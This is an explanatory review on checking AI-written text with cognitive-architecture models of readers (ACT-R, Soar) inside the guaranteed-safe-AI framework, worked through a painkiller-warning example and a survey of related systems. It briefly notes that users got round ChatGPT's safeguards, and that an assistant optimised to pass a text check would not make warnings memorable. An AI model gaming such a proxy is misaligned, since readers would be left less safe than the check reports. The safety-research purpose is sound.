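# Cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar as inspectable models of readers

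## Checking AI text against a model of its reader

A cognitive architecture is a computer program that models the parts of a mind that stay the same across tasks, namely its memories, its cycle of thought and action, and its ways of learning. ACT-R and Soar are two of the most prominent. To simulate a person doing a particular task, such as mental arithmetic or driving, a researcher adds knowledge of that task, runs the program, and compares its answers, errors and response times with those of real people. Because the modeller has to write the mechanisms down, someone else can look up why the simulated person forgot a fact or took a second longer. This could be useful in AI safety, because an AI system that writes text affects the world largely through the people who read that text. A model of the reader might let a developer check a text for harmful effects before anyone sees it.

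Suppose a woman with a headache asks an AI assistant how much of a common painkiller she can take. The answer includes the correct dose and daily limit, and a warning that many cold remedies contain the same drug, so someone who takes both can exceed the limit without noticing. She reads it in the morning. By evening she has a cold and is deciding how much of the cold remedy in her cupboard to take. Every sentence in the answer is true, but the answer is safe only if she remembers the warning then.

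A manufacturer can test a printed leaflet on volunteers and then keep the wording fixed. An AI assistant writes a new answer to each question, so nobody can test every answer on people first. Checking each answer therefore requires a stand-in for the reader.

### The guaranteed safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework that has a place for such a stand-in. The position paper argues that testers can find failures in an AI system but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. For systems that matter as much as aircraft or nuclear plants, the paper proposes that developers should have to supply a quantitative guarantee, and it divides the work of producing one among three components.

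The world model is a mathematical description of what the AI system's output does to the world. The safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that proves that the output meets the specification, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it does not. Any such proof holds relative to the world model, so it is weak evidence about the real world if the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how model error weakens the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved the specification for n steps, then the specification holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a reader model that errs once in a hundred exchanges, the bound over a conversation of twenty exchanges is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. A reader model that looks accurate on a single answer could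 therefore support only a weak guarantee for a long conversation.

For the painkiller, write x for the text of the answer. A specification might require that P(overdose | x) stay below one in a thousand. The probability splits into two parts:

P(overdose | x) = P(forgets | x) · P(overdose | forgets, x) + P(remembers | x) · P(overdose | remembers, x)

Suppose 10% of readers forget the warning and a fifth of those take both products, which is 2% of all readers. If 0.5% of the readers who remember the warning also take both, that adds 0.45%, for a total of 2.45%. The answer would fail the specification by a wide margin, and it would still fail if every reader remembered the warning, because 0.5% would overdose. A model of memory supplies P(forgets | x) and P(remembers | x), but a theory of memory alone does not supply the other two factors, which concern what people believe and do.

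The formula also shows why the world model has to include the reader. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a verifier can check only relations between a system's input and its output, whereas the property people care about usually relates the input to an outcome. For example, a simple text search can check that the answer to a question about a drug contains the warning. But the answer would pass even if the warning came in the ninth paragraph, after the dose and under a heading about storage, or used words the reader didn't understand. The presence of the warning is a proxy for safety, and Dalrymple and colleagues caution that a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions may stop doing so once a system optimises for it. Training an assistant to pass the text search would not train it to make the warning memorable.

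One of the paper's examples has this gap. It sketches a medical agent that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatment, with a world model that covers the human body and environmental factors that contribute to disease. The sketch doesn't represent the patient as someone who reads the advice and might misread or forget it. The paper probably omits this for brevity, since the example is only a few lines long and the sketch for self-driving cars does list models of humans and their preferences. The paper also discusses a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice, and acknowledges that a robust specification would need a very detailed world model, because the harm depends on many facts about the world in complicated ways. Those facts include what the reader remembers of the advice.

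### Where a reader model would fall

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on six levels by how much safety each would provide if built successfully. The right-hand column below applies their scale to the painkiller case, which they did not do themselves.

| Level | World model | What it would mean for a reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design | The assistant includes warnings because raters liked answers with warnings |
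| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A language model plays the patient and reports what dose it would take |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to specific human-made models | A learned system proposes causal accounts of forgetting, and psychologists compare them with published theories |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-generated, that human experts have fully audited | Psychologists have examined every mechanism and number in a model of memory and choice |
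| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Someone has derived forgetting from the physics of the brain |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | The answer is safe even for a reader who does the opposite of what it advises |

An expert-audited reader model belongs at Level 3. It would be probabilistic, because people differ and memory is noisy, and causal, because it would represent what makes a reader forget. No psychological theory today can reach Level 4, and hardly any useful advice about doses would pass at Level 5. A model built on ACT-R or Soar is a natural candidate for Level 3, but it could also serve at Level 2 as one of the human-made theories that people test a learned system against.

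This placement holds only if the audit covers the whole path from the text to the outcome. Suppose experts have approved the memory mechanisms, but a language model first converts the assistant's prose into the records that the simulated memory stores. That conversion is a Level 1 black box, and if it drops the word "not" from the warning, every later step works correctly but on the wrong information. The framework allows a single system to mix levels, but a guarantee about the outcome can be no stronger than the weakest step.

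A reader model for this job must therefore meet four requirements. First, it must accept open text, because the assistant may write anything and the check is useless if a modeller must prepare each answer by hand. Second, it must predict the outcome named in the specification, which for the painkiller is a dose chosen some ten hours after reading. Predicting reading speed well is not enough. Third, it must state its uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to represent both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, which cannot be given a number, and to mark the domain in which it applies. A reader model tested on healthy students should give a wide margin of error when the reader is eighty and feverish. Fourth, outsiders must be able to audit it. The paper's argument for this is partly political: in other safety-critical industries, a developer has to state the assumptions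 behind a safety claim, and a regulator can then dispute them.

These demands conflict because a model that accepts a wider range of text needs more knowledge of language and the world, which leaves more to audit. Much of the disagreement over how to model readers is about whether a builder should first sacrifice range or ease of auditing.

### What a cognitive architecture contains

John Laird, one of Soar's creators, defines a cognitive architecture in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) as the task-independent memory systems, data representations, processes and interfaces of an intelligent agent. His comparison usefully distinguishes what the architecture fixes from what an agent knows. Learning does not change the modules or the connections between them. The memories hold knowledge of particular tasks, which the modeller writes in or the agent learns.

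Working memory holds the situation as the agent perceives it, its goals, and anything it has just recalled. Long-term memory has two parts. Declarative memory stores facts and experiences in records that ACT-R modellers call chunks. Procedural memory stores skills as production rules, which are if-then rules whose conditions test the contents of working memory and whose actions change them. The architecture repeatedly selects one action that suits the current contents of working memory and carries it out. In models of human behaviour, each step takes about 50 milliseconds. An action may move a hand, shift attention or request a fact from declarative memory. Planning and language have no modules of their own; on this view, they arise from long sequences of these steps.

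A fact in declarative memory cannot affect behaviour until it is retrieved into working memory, and the system can make only one retrieval at a time. When the woman with the painkiller chooses a dose in the evening, a production rule might request a fact about the drug. Declarative memory returns the chunk that best fits the request, favouring chunks she has used recently and often (a chunk's activation measures this advantage). That chunk could easily be the dose, which she has recalled twice since breakfast, rather than the warning, which she read once. The next rule would then act on the dose, and the warning would remain in her memory without being retrieved.

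This example is an illustration, not a published simulation, and a small change would reverse the result. If a modeller added a rule that makes the reader try to recall any warnings before she settles on a dose, she would be much more likely to recall the warning, which she might otherwise never look for. The rule is task knowledge, and ACT-R's fixed machinery does not determine whether a given reader has it. An auditor who checked only the architecture would therefore miss the assumption that the prediction depends on.

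The idea of a single program for the whole mind goes back to the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell. His *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990) called for one set of mechanisms to explain results that psychologists had explained with many small, separate theories. Working architectures already existed by then. John Anderson began the line that led to ACT-R in the 1970s with ACT (Adaptive Control of Thought). *A Novel Skill Modeling Approach* (2025) recounts that he later tried to make the model more mathematically consistent through what he called rational analysis, and that the R was added to the name in the 1990s. The paper counts more than 700 articles related to ACT-R. Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created Soar, whose name stands for State, Operator And Result.

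ACT-R and Soar have much the same parts, but ACT-R is meant primarily to model human behaviour and Soar to support general AI agents with complex abilities. Laird writes that their secondary purposes overlap, since engineers have put ACT-R into working agents and psychologists have modelled people in Soar. Their designs still reflect the difference in primary purpose. ACT-R confines working memory to a small fixed set of slots, called buffers, so a model has to repeatedly store intermediate results in long-term memory and retrieve them. Soar places no limit on working memory, which Laird says makes complex agents easier to develop but makes Soar less likely to capture how people manage short-term memory. ACT-R is therefore a better starting point for predicting whether someone will forget a warning.

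### Whether anyone has proposed this use

Searches of preprints up to October 2026 found no published proposal to use ACT-R or Soar to check AI-written text by its effect on readers. The searches did not cover forums or the wider web, so an informal proposal may well exist. Several projects come close in different ways.

The work closest in structure comes from nuclear engineering. Operators of modern reactors work through menus on screens, and Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, propose a system that limits what an AI assistant may do according to the operator's predicted state. A language model writes ACT-R code for the steps of an operating procedure. This "cognitive twin" simulates how the operator would search the screen, remember and click, in order to predict how long the procedure will take. The system turns that time into a lognormal distribution (with shape parameter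 0.28, following guidance from the US nuclear regulator) and uses it to calculate the probability of an error caused by lack of time. A separate component, based on a language model, estimates the probability of a cognitive error. A Bayesian network combines the two probabilities, and if the risk passes a threshold, the assistant may only make suggestions, which a human must approve.

That is a kind of reader model placed between an AI system and its user, but it does less than the model in the painkiller case. It takes in a fixed procedure that another component has already mapped to screen positions, and it predicts time and workload, not what an operator will believe or remember after reading free prose. The gate uses probabilities and does not provide proof. The evidence is not strong either. Xiao and colleagues report that predicted times agreed closely with logs of cursor movements,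 but they recruited three graduate students, who produced about three hours of simulator data, and a later passage of the paper mentions six participants.

The closest argument is in Worden's draft paper *AI and World Models* (2026), which holds that a world model guarding a language model must cover people's minds as well as physical events, because much of the harm from AI text happens among people. Worden wants a module between the user and the language model that tracks their common ground, meaning the facts that both sides of a conversation take as shared, and that can veto a reply. In his existing computational model of common ground, each fact has a probability and a degree of prominence that depends on how recently it came up. This prominence resembles activation in ACT-R, though he mentions neither ACT-R nor Soar. He also insists on ordinary symbolic programming because, he argues,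 nobody can prove general properties of a large neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues are less strict and allow for methods that extract readable algorithms from trained networks. Worden calls converting arbitrary words into symbols a challenging problem at the frontier of language research, and the same problem could undermine the audit of an ACT-R reader.

Software designers have long used simulated people. The glossary of *Artificial Intelligence: humans at the heart of algorithms* describes *programmable user models*, a family of Soar-based models that served as surrogate users so that designers could try out interfaces on them. A recent successor, *COGENT* (Chi, Davies and colleagues, 2026), borrows from ACT-R but uses language models to handle perception, memory retrieval, appraisal and choice for a simulated desktop user. Each part passes an explicit record to the next, and a researcher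 can edit the memory to change what the simulated user does. With an empty memory, it closes a window by clicking, but with a stored keyboard shortcut, it uses the shortcut. The system exactly predicted 59.8% of 1,208 recorded human actions, compared with 53.7% for a plain agent instructed to simulate a user. Researchers can inspect the records but not the language models that write them, so in the framework the system would be a set of Level 1 boxes with readable labels between them. It is intended for interface research, and its benchmark covers clicks and keystrokes.

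Research on phishing comes closer to modeling how text affects what readers do. *Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans* (2024) cites earlier models of how people respond to emails. These models use instance-based learning, which predicts a decision from specific past cases rather than abstract rules. The paper distinguishes this approach from both ACT-R and Soar. Soar has already been used to check a language model's output, but not as a model of the reader. The robot system in *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) includes a Soar agent that compares a language model's replies with what the agent knows about the current situation. This check can catch a false statement about the room, but it wouldn't help with the painkiller answer, which contains no false statements.

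Bingham, Jara-Ettinger, Mackevicius and colleagues, in their chapter of *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), make the general argument that cognitive architectures could help with safety. Architectures consist of distinct modules with clear interfaces, so engineers can inspect and verify each component independently. The chapter's authors acknowledge that most existing architectures explain a small set of psychological phenomena in narrow tasks, and that experts have built them by hand over many years. They propose a new and much broader kind of architecture, which they believe a concerted effort could build with present technology.

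There are three positions on how to represent the reader in the world model. The case for architectures is that ACT-R and Soar rest on stated mechanisms that experts can examine, and already predict a good deal about memory, time and practice. The case for learned simulators, usually language models trained on records of human responses, is that they can take in any text, even if nobody can tell how they reach their predictions. Bounding describes only the range of things a reader might do, without predicting which they will do, and a text passes if it is safe across that whole range.

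## The case for ACT-R and Soar: fixed mechanisms that predict memory, time and practice

The case for architectures starts from Newell's objection to small, separate theories. A model of memory for lists and a model of typing can each fit their own experiments while assuming different durations for a single mental step. Newell wrote that a theory of only one part of the mind "flirts with trouble from the start", because almost everything a person does draws on most of the mind at once. The woman with the painkiller reads a warning, stores it, recalls it or fails to, weighs it against a blocked nose, and reaches for a packet. Separate theories of those steps would not explain how the steps fit together.

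*An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) takes up Newell's argument and adds a practical one. Psychologists usually collect data first, then estimate a model's parameters from the data and judge the fit, which Anderson and colleagues call postdiction. But people who design school courses or military exercises need predictions before any data exist, and so does anyone who wants to check a text before people read it. ACT-R modellers therefore try to set as many parameters as they can in advance. A cycle of thought takes 50 milliseconds, the eye needs 85 milliseconds to encode an object, and memories decay at a standard rate. The times for hand movements come unchanged from EPIC, another architecture. A modeller who builds a reader inherits these values from experiments on other tasks, and so has less freedom to adjust the simulated reader to suit an argument.

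### How ACT-R takes a step

Besides declarative memory, ACT-R has a visual module that identifies objects, a manual module that moves the hands, and a goal module that keeps track of what the person is trying to do. Each module has a buffer that holds one chunk at a time. The production rules can read the buffers but not the workings of the modules, much as a person is aware of a fact she has just recalled but not of the search that found it.

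When several rules match the contents of the buffers on the same cycle, ACT-R fires only the one with the highest utility, a numerical estimate of how worthwhile the rule is. The modules work at the same time, so the eyes can move to the next word while memory searches for a fact. Anderson (1996), in *ACT*, describes complex thought as the product of many such small units of knowledge, with activation selecting the ones that suit the current situation.

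The limit of one rule at a time leads to testable predictions. Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment in which people named the pitch of a tone aloud and pressed a key to show where a mark had appeared. The spoken task took 445 milliseconds on average and the keypress 279 when done separately, compared with 456 and 283 when done together, so neither task slowed the other much. In the ACT-R simulation, the one-rule limit causes little delay because the tone takes longer to detect than the mark, so the two tasks hardly ever need a rule at the same moment. The architecture also implies that two well-practised tasks using different senses and limbs can delay each other by at most 50 milliseconds, the length of one cycle. Researchers who later looked for the worst possible overlap found that 50 milliseconds was within the plausible range, though they thought 20 to 40 more likely.

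### From past use to recall

Whether the woman recalls the warning depends on the activation of its chunk, which ACT-R calculates as the sum of a part for the chunk's history and a part for the present situation:

A = B + Σ WⱼSⱼ

The history part, B, is the base-level activation:

B = ln(Σ tⱼ^(−d))

Here tⱼ is the time in seconds since the chunk's jth use, and d is the rate of decay, which modellers nearly always set to 0.5. At that rate, a use 100 seconds ago adds 0.1 to the sum and a use 10 seconds ago adds about 0.32, so recent uses count for more and repeated uses add up. The formula comes from Anderson and Schooler's study of how an item's past occurrences in the environment predict whether someone will need it again. They found that the formula tracks the log odds that someone will need the item, so on this account people mostly forget what they are unlikely to need.

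The second part comes from retrieval cues, such as the name of a drug that the woman has in mind. Each cue j has an attentional weight Wⱼ, and ACT-R divides the weight equally among the cues. The strength of the link from a cue to the chunk is

Sⱼ = S − ln(fanⱼ)

where S is the strength of a link from a cue that leads to only one fact, and the fan is the number of facts attached to the cue. A cue that leads to many facts gives each of them less help. This is how ACT-R represents interference.

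Activation then determines both how long a retrieval takes and how likely it is to succeed:

T = F·e^(−A)

P = 1 / (1 + e^((τ − A)/s))

F converts activation into seconds, τ is the threshold at which retrieval succeeds half the time, and s measures the noise in activation.

Suppose the woman read the warning 100 seconds ago and reread it 10 seconds ago. She now wonders whether to take the cold remedy. She has two cues in mind, the painkiller and the remedy, each with a weight of 0.5. The illustrative parameter values are S = 1.5, F = 0.2 seconds, τ = 0 and s = 0.3. In the middle column below, both cues lead only to the warning. In the right-hand column, the answer also mentioned that the painkiller is best taken with food, so the painkiller cue leads to two facts.

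| | Cues lead only to the warning | Painkiller cue also leads to a rival statement |
|---|---|---|
| Base-level activation | −0.88 | −0.88 |
| Contribution of the remedy cue | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Contribution of the painkiller cue | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Total activation (from unrounded values) | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Retrieval time | 107 ms | 152 ms |
| Chance of failure | 11% | 28% |

Adding a true and harmless sentence about food more than doubled the chance that she fails to recall the warning. The table shows that the whole loss of activation comes from the painkiller cue, whose contribution fell by 0.5 × ln 2, or about 0.35. Base-level activation is the same in both columns, so the passage of time doesn't explain the loss. A developer could remove the sentence about food, word it so that it doesn't share the cue, or have the answer repeat the warning. In this model, one more reading about 34 seconds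 before she tries to recall the warning would bring activation back to 0.62. Advocates of architectures mean this kind of diagnosis when they say that the causes of a prediction can be inspected.

The retrieval times in the table are probably too short. Anderson and colleagues compared many ACT-R models and found that F is usually close to 0.35e^τ. With a threshold of 0, F would be 0.35 seconds, and the times would be 188 and 265 milliseconds. The chances of failure would stay the same, because the equation for them does not include F.

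A dose chosen in the evening, ten hours after the woman read the answer, is a much harder case. Both uses of the warning are then about 36,000 seconds old, so base-level activation falls to −4.55, and total activation is −3.05 even when neither cue has a rival. The model predicts that she will almost certainly fail to recall the warning if the threshold τ is 0, but will fail 54% of the time if it is −3 and only 4% of the time if it is −4. The threshold has varied substantially from model to model, so a developer would need data on readers over similar delays to set it. Modellers have also fitted memory over longer intervals by assuming that psychological time slows down once an experimental session ends, which would raise her predicted chance of recall.

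### A test of the memory equations

The memory equations work best for experiments where people learn a fixed set of facts. Anderson and colleagues reanalyse one such experiment, which Pirolli and Anderson published in 1985. Participants practised recognising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" over ten days. Some people and places appeared in one sentence and others in three. Participants were slower when the person or place appeared in three sentences, and they became faster with practice in every condition.

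ACT-R accounts for both effects with the equations above. If a person uses a fact n times at a steady rate, its base-level activation is roughly a constant plus 0.5 ln n. Retrieval time is proportional to e^(−A), so it falls in proportion to 1/√n and halves with four times as much practice. For the fan effect, the model gives each of the three content words in a sentence a weight of one third. When both person and place appear in three sentences, activation drops by two thirds of ln 3, or 0.73. The model implies that someone would need about 4.3 times as much practice to recognise such a sentence as fast as one whose person and place appear in no other sentence.

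The predicted times correlated with the observed ones at 0.986. Anderson and colleagues estimated two numbers from the data: 597 milliseconds for reading the words and pressing the key, and 890 milliseconds for F. These only shift and stretch the curve, so they cannot produce the correlation. The fit is therefore an impressive test of the equations' shape, but it is weaker evidence about the painkiller case, because participants saw the same short sentences for ten days, whereas the woman reads several new paragraphs once.

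### Choosing between rules and combining them

Recall also depends on whether the woman tries to recall anything, and that depends on which of her production rules fires. In the 2004 version of ACT-R, the utility of a rule is

U = PG − C

where P is the estimated probability that the rule will lead to the goal, G is the value of the goal, and C is the expected cost, usually in time. Utilities are noisy, so the best rule doesn't always win. When two rules match, ACT-R chooses the first with probability

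1 / (1 + e^(−(U₁ − U₂)/t))

where t sets the amount of noise and is usually about 0.5. Experience with a rule updates P and C. More recent versions use a simpler scheme, which Laird describes in his comparison of the architectures. When a reward arrives, ACT-R adjusts the utility of every rule that has fired since the previous reward.

Anderson and colleagues illustrate the 2004 scheme with an experiment in which people guessed which of two buttons would light up. One lit up 90% of the time and the other 10%. The model started with no preference and, like the participants, chose the likelier button more often over 48 trials. In the long run it would choose that button 86% of the time. Always choosing it would give the most correct guesses, but people often choose each option roughly as often as it occurs, and ACT-R reproduces this.

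The same arithmetic applies to someone who has a painkiller in her hand. Suppose she has one rule that takes the dose she remembers and another that first searches memory for warnings. If both have always turned out well but the search costs one unit more, she will skip it 88% of the time. She doesn't need to be careless for this to happen. It is enough that past warnings never mattered to her. (This example is invented, and the cost is a guess.)

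ACT-R also learns new rules through production compilation. Anderson and colleagues illustrate this with someone who has memorised that the word "vanilla" goes with the number 7. At first she needs two rules, one to retrieve the number that goes with the word on the screen and another to type it. Compilation merges them into a single rule that types 7 when "vanilla" appears, which saves a cycle and a retrieval. The merged rule starts with a low utility, so it replaces the original two only after ACT-R has rebuilt it many times. According to ACT-R, people speed up with practice because merged rules gradually take over and memories strengthen with use.

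### A skill learned from instructions

Anderson and colleagues tested all these mechanisms together on a simplified naval radar task. Sixteen people learned to select aircraft, gather information about them and classify them through menus of function keys. Over 20 six-minute scenarios across two days, the average number of aircraft they identified rose from 12.1 to 30.4 out of 32. The model received the same instructions, plus general rules for following instructions. The researchers estimated only two parameters from the data, the retrieval threshold and the time the model takes to interpret a menu label.

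The model's times fell much as the participants' did. Its last keystroke, which saves an entry, took 1.738 seconds at the start and 0.300 seconds at the end. Anderson and colleagues report that the model at first spent 368 milliseconds failing to recall where the save button was, then 620 milliseconds finding the button, reading its label and returning to the instructions. Most of the remaining time went on rules that looked up what to do next. By the end, a compiled rule requested the keypress directly, and the only delay left was the finger movement, which took 150 milliseconds to return, 50 to start and 100 to strike. When the researchers switched off compilation or the learning of button locations, the model improved much less.

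This is probably the best single demonstration of the advocates' case, because the model configured itself from instructions and few of its numbers came from the data. However, the researchers rewrote the instructions in a stilted format that the model could process, and assumed that it remembered them perfectly. A reader model can't assume perfect memory, because it is meant to predict what people forget. The model also never looked at parts of the screen that contained no information, whereas 51% of the participants' eye movements went there or off the screen.

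Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that keystrokes are indirect evidence about goals and retrievals, so they looked for more direct evidence in brain scans. Participants solved equations in an invented algebra over five days. In an ACT-R model of the task, the estimated time for each retrieval fell from 650 to 334 milliseconds. If so, a region of the prefrontal cortex that the researchers associate with retrieval should respond less after practice, and not at all to problems that need no retrieval. A parietal region that they associate with holding the equation in mind should change little. The scans matched these predictions, but not the one for the basal ganglia, which carry out the production rules in ACT-R. Rules fire at a steady rate regardless of practice, so activity there should have stayed level. Instead, it rose on the first day but not on the fifth, and Anderson and colleagues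 had no theory of why.

### How Soar decides

*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review, compares the two control cycles and finds that they differ mainly in how they choose what to do next. ACT-R lets its rules compete and fires the winner. Soar selects an operator, and if its knowledge doesn't determine which one to select or how to carry it out, it opens a separate space to work out the answer.

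An operator is a possible action, such as moving a hand, adding two numbers or searching memory. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes a cycle with five phases. In the input phase, Soar adds new perceptions and retrieved memories to working memory. In the elaboration phase, all the rules that match fire in parallel. Some draw simple conclusions from the situation, some propose operators, and some add preferences among the proposals, for instance that one is better than another or that Soar should reject one. Once no more rules fire, a fixed procedure uses the preferences to select one operator. More rules then apply that operator, and in the output phase, Soar sends any commands to the muscles or to memory.

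Suppose a Soar agent models the woman with the cold. When she looks at the packet, the agent's rules propose taking the remedy, waiting until morning and rereading the answer on her phone. If its preferences don't determine which to select, Soar reaches an impasse. Laird distinguishes three kinds of impasse: no rule proposes an operator, several are proposed but the preferences don't settle the choice, or Soar has selected an operator but lacks the rules to carry it out.

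When Soar reaches an impasse, it creates a substate, which is linked to the original state and can use any of the agent's knowledge. In the substate, the simulated woman might imagine taking the remedy, search her memory for its ingredients, and recall that it contains the drug she took at lunch. She would then create a preference against taking it. Soar passes that preference back to the original state, which ends the impasse, and deletes the substate. Laird calls this "going meta" because the agent reasons about its own lack of an answer. This reasoning takes time, and Soar lets an agent that is short of time settle for a poor or even random choice.

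Chunking turns that reasoning into a new rule. Soar traces the result back through the rules that produced it and identifies which facts about the original situation they tested. Those facts become the conditions of the new rule, and the result becomes its action. The woman's rule might be to reject this remedy if she is considering it and has taken the painkiller today. The next time, the rule would fire immediately, without an impasse or a memory search. Laird writes that the latest version of chunking ensures that a new rule is correct relative to the reasoning in the substate. But if the woman failed to recall the warning and wrongly decided that the remedy was fine, Soar would turn that mistake into a rule too.

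Soar divides declarative memory into semantic and episodic memory. Semantic memory holds general facts, such as what a remedy contains, and Soar retrieves them with the base-level and spreading activation that ACT-R introduced. Episodic memory holds snapshots of what the agent was experiencing. The agent searches it by describing part of a past situation, and Soar returns the best match, favouring recent episodes. The agent can then replay what happened before or after.

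This division would affect what a simulated reader remembers. Soar automatically stores an episode at the end of every decision, but it does not automatically add facts to semantic memory. A Soar reader would therefore remember reading the answer that morning, but would know the warning as a fact only if one of its rules had stored it. ACT-R adds a chunk to memory whenever a buffer clears, so its reader would store the warning by moving on to the next thought. Laird also mentions Soar agents that imagine a future situation, store it, and recall it when that situation arises. A reader who pictured herself holding a cold remedy would be doing the same. The painkiller answer may depend most on this kind of remembering, which ACT-R's recall equations do not describe by themselves.

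### Practice in Soar

The link between chunking and practice is older than Soar. When people repeat a task, their time falls roughly as a power of the number of trials N:

T = BN^(−α)

Here B is the time on the first trial and α is the rate of learning. The curve is steep at first and then flattens. In *Learning by Chunking*, Rosenbloom and Newell (1982) proposed that people get faster because they learn to treat larger and larger patterns as single units. In their account, people learn patterns at a constant rate, but large patterns come up less often than small ones, so each new pattern helps on fewer occasions.

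Rosenbloom and Newell tested the idea on a task with ten lights and ten buttons, in which a person presses the buttons that match the lights that are on. With at least one light on, there are 1,023 combinations. A given pattern across two of the lights turns up on about a quarter of trials, and one across all ten on about one in a thousand. Each trial took the model 13 cycles, plus 31 for every pattern it had to process. A trial with five patterns took 168 cycles, but only 44 once the model had learned to process them as one pattern. Over 72,633 simulated trials, the practice curve was close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, as the human curve was over 76,725 trials.

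The match is less direct than those totals suggest. Rosenbloom and Newell ran the full model for only nine trials, with five of the lights, and used a faster program to estimate the rest. They compared the shapes of the curves because the model measures time in cycles rather than seconds. They also ran the model on a system called Xaps2 rather than Soar, which has been in use since 1983, according to the *Introduction* to the current Soar manual.

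A later test used Diag, a Soar model that finds faults in a simple control panel. Ritter and Bibby built it and, in *Modeling how, when, and what is learned in a simple fault-finding task* (2008), compared its learning with that of ten people who each solved a series of 20 faults. Penn State's *Diag files* (2013), which make the model and data public, report a high correlation for eight of the ten. Penn State's *computer model can predict human behavior and learning* reports that, in most cases, the model came within two to four seconds of a person's time on a problem. Diag follows each person through their own sequence of problems, which is harder than fitting an average. The two people it failed to fit also matter, because a safety check needs to cover readers who don't behave as the model predicts.

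Modellers who use Soar to imitate people repeatedly have to slow its learning. Rosenbloom and Newell found that a model which learned at every opportunity would master all 1,023 combinations in three or four passes, so they let it learn only one time in a hundred. The files for Diag include a setting for human-like learning and one for AI-like learning, in which Soar learns more at once. *Rule Learning and the Power Law* compares a Soar model of a scheduling task with 14 people and reports a general fit, but the task was easier for the model, which also improved faster. The likely reason, based on Laird's comparison of the architectures, is that Soar uses a new rule as soon as it has learned it, whereas ACT-R must learn the same rule repeatedly before the rule takes over. To model human learning closely, Laird and his colleagues had to change Soar to require repetition too. A reader model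 based on unmodified Soar would probably overestimate how much people learn from reading something once.

*Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) says that both architectures coherently explain the general trend, but that the smooth curve hides plateaus and slumps, periods when a learner stops improving or gets worse. The scheduling model explains some of this irregularity, since chunking speeds up particular steps at particular moments and the power law appears only on average. Someone who checks text for safety would still want to know about the slumps, when a practised person makes a mistake that the average doesn't predict.

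### The Common Model of Cognition

Advocates also point out that ACT-R and Soar have grown alike even though their designers had different aims. In 2017, Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom described the structure shared by ACT-R, Soar and Rosenbloom's architecture Sigma. They called it the Standard Model of the Mind and later renamed it the Common Model of Cognition. The similarity between ACT-R and Soar is some evidence that a mind like ours needs this structure.

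The agreement between ACT-R and Soar is weaker evidence than it would be if the two groups had worked independently. Soar took its activation equations from ACT-R, Anderson and colleagues note that production compilation resembles Soar's chunking, and both groups built on Newell's ideas. The agreement is also general. Laird and colleagues write that the Common Model leaves out mechanisms and implementations, so nobody could use it to calculate how likely a reader is to forget a warning. The model gives an auditor an agreed list of parts to look for in a reader model, but the equations still have to come from ACT-R, Soar or a similar architecture.

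The model originally covered routine thinking, in which working memory holds only the task and the person's goals. In *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025) add reasoning about one's own mind. They propose that a person reasons about her own thinking with the same cycle she uses for everything else, if information about that thinking reaches working memory. They reject the alternative of a separate supervisor that watches the rest of the system.

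They propose three additions for this purpose. The first is a report on the state of each module, which could include confidence in a memory or the feeling of knowing an answer but being unable to retrieve it. The second is episodic memory, so that a person can recall how she reached a conclusion. The third is a way to imagine past or future situations without confusing them with the present. Soar already has episodic memory and uses substates for imagined situations. ACT-R supports only some of the functions of episodic memory, and its modellers rely on conventions to mark what is imagined.

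One of their examples is a Wordle player who thinks of the word "tripe", which is uncommon but feels familiar. The player cannot remember seeing it as a past answer, but reasons that it probably was one, because an uncommon word could hardly feel so familiar for any other reason, and discards it. The woman with the cold remedy might do something similar. If she cannot recall the warning but has a feeling that the answer mentioned cold remedies, she can reread the answer, and the failed retrieval does no harm. A model without this ability would predict that she forgot the warning, but not that she would reread the answer. The proposal is so far a framework with three worked examples, and Laird and colleagues don't fit it to human data.

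*Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) takes up one part of the problem with the Common Model and ACT-R. It notes that models of metacognition are still scarce, and studies the "metacognitive threshold", the minimum strength a mental state needs before a person notices it. The threshold varies, and people can reliably lower it. Two readers with equally faint memories of the warning could therefore act differently if only one notices her doubt and goes back to check.

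## The case for simulators learned from human data

A modeller would have to write rules to make an ACT-R reader notice her doubt and go back to the answer. A reader who skims would need different rules, as would one who phones her sister instead. Supporters of learned simulators would rather train one system on records of what people did in many situations, so that it learns the regularities from the data.

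With such a system, a developer could supply the assistant's answer, add a line like "That evening you have a cold, and you decide to take", and read off the probability of each dose without first converting the prose into chunks. The output would be P(overdose | x), the quantity named in the specification, which already combines the effects of memory, belief and choice. The example is invented, but Centaur, the most prominent simulator of this kind, works the same way on psychological experiments.

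### Building and scoring Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta AI language model with 70 billion parameters. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, covering 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each trial in the resulting dataset, Psych-101, describes what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. The researchers then trained Llama to predict only the key presses. They kept the original parameters fixed and adjusted only an added set 0.15% as large, which took about five days on one graphics processor.

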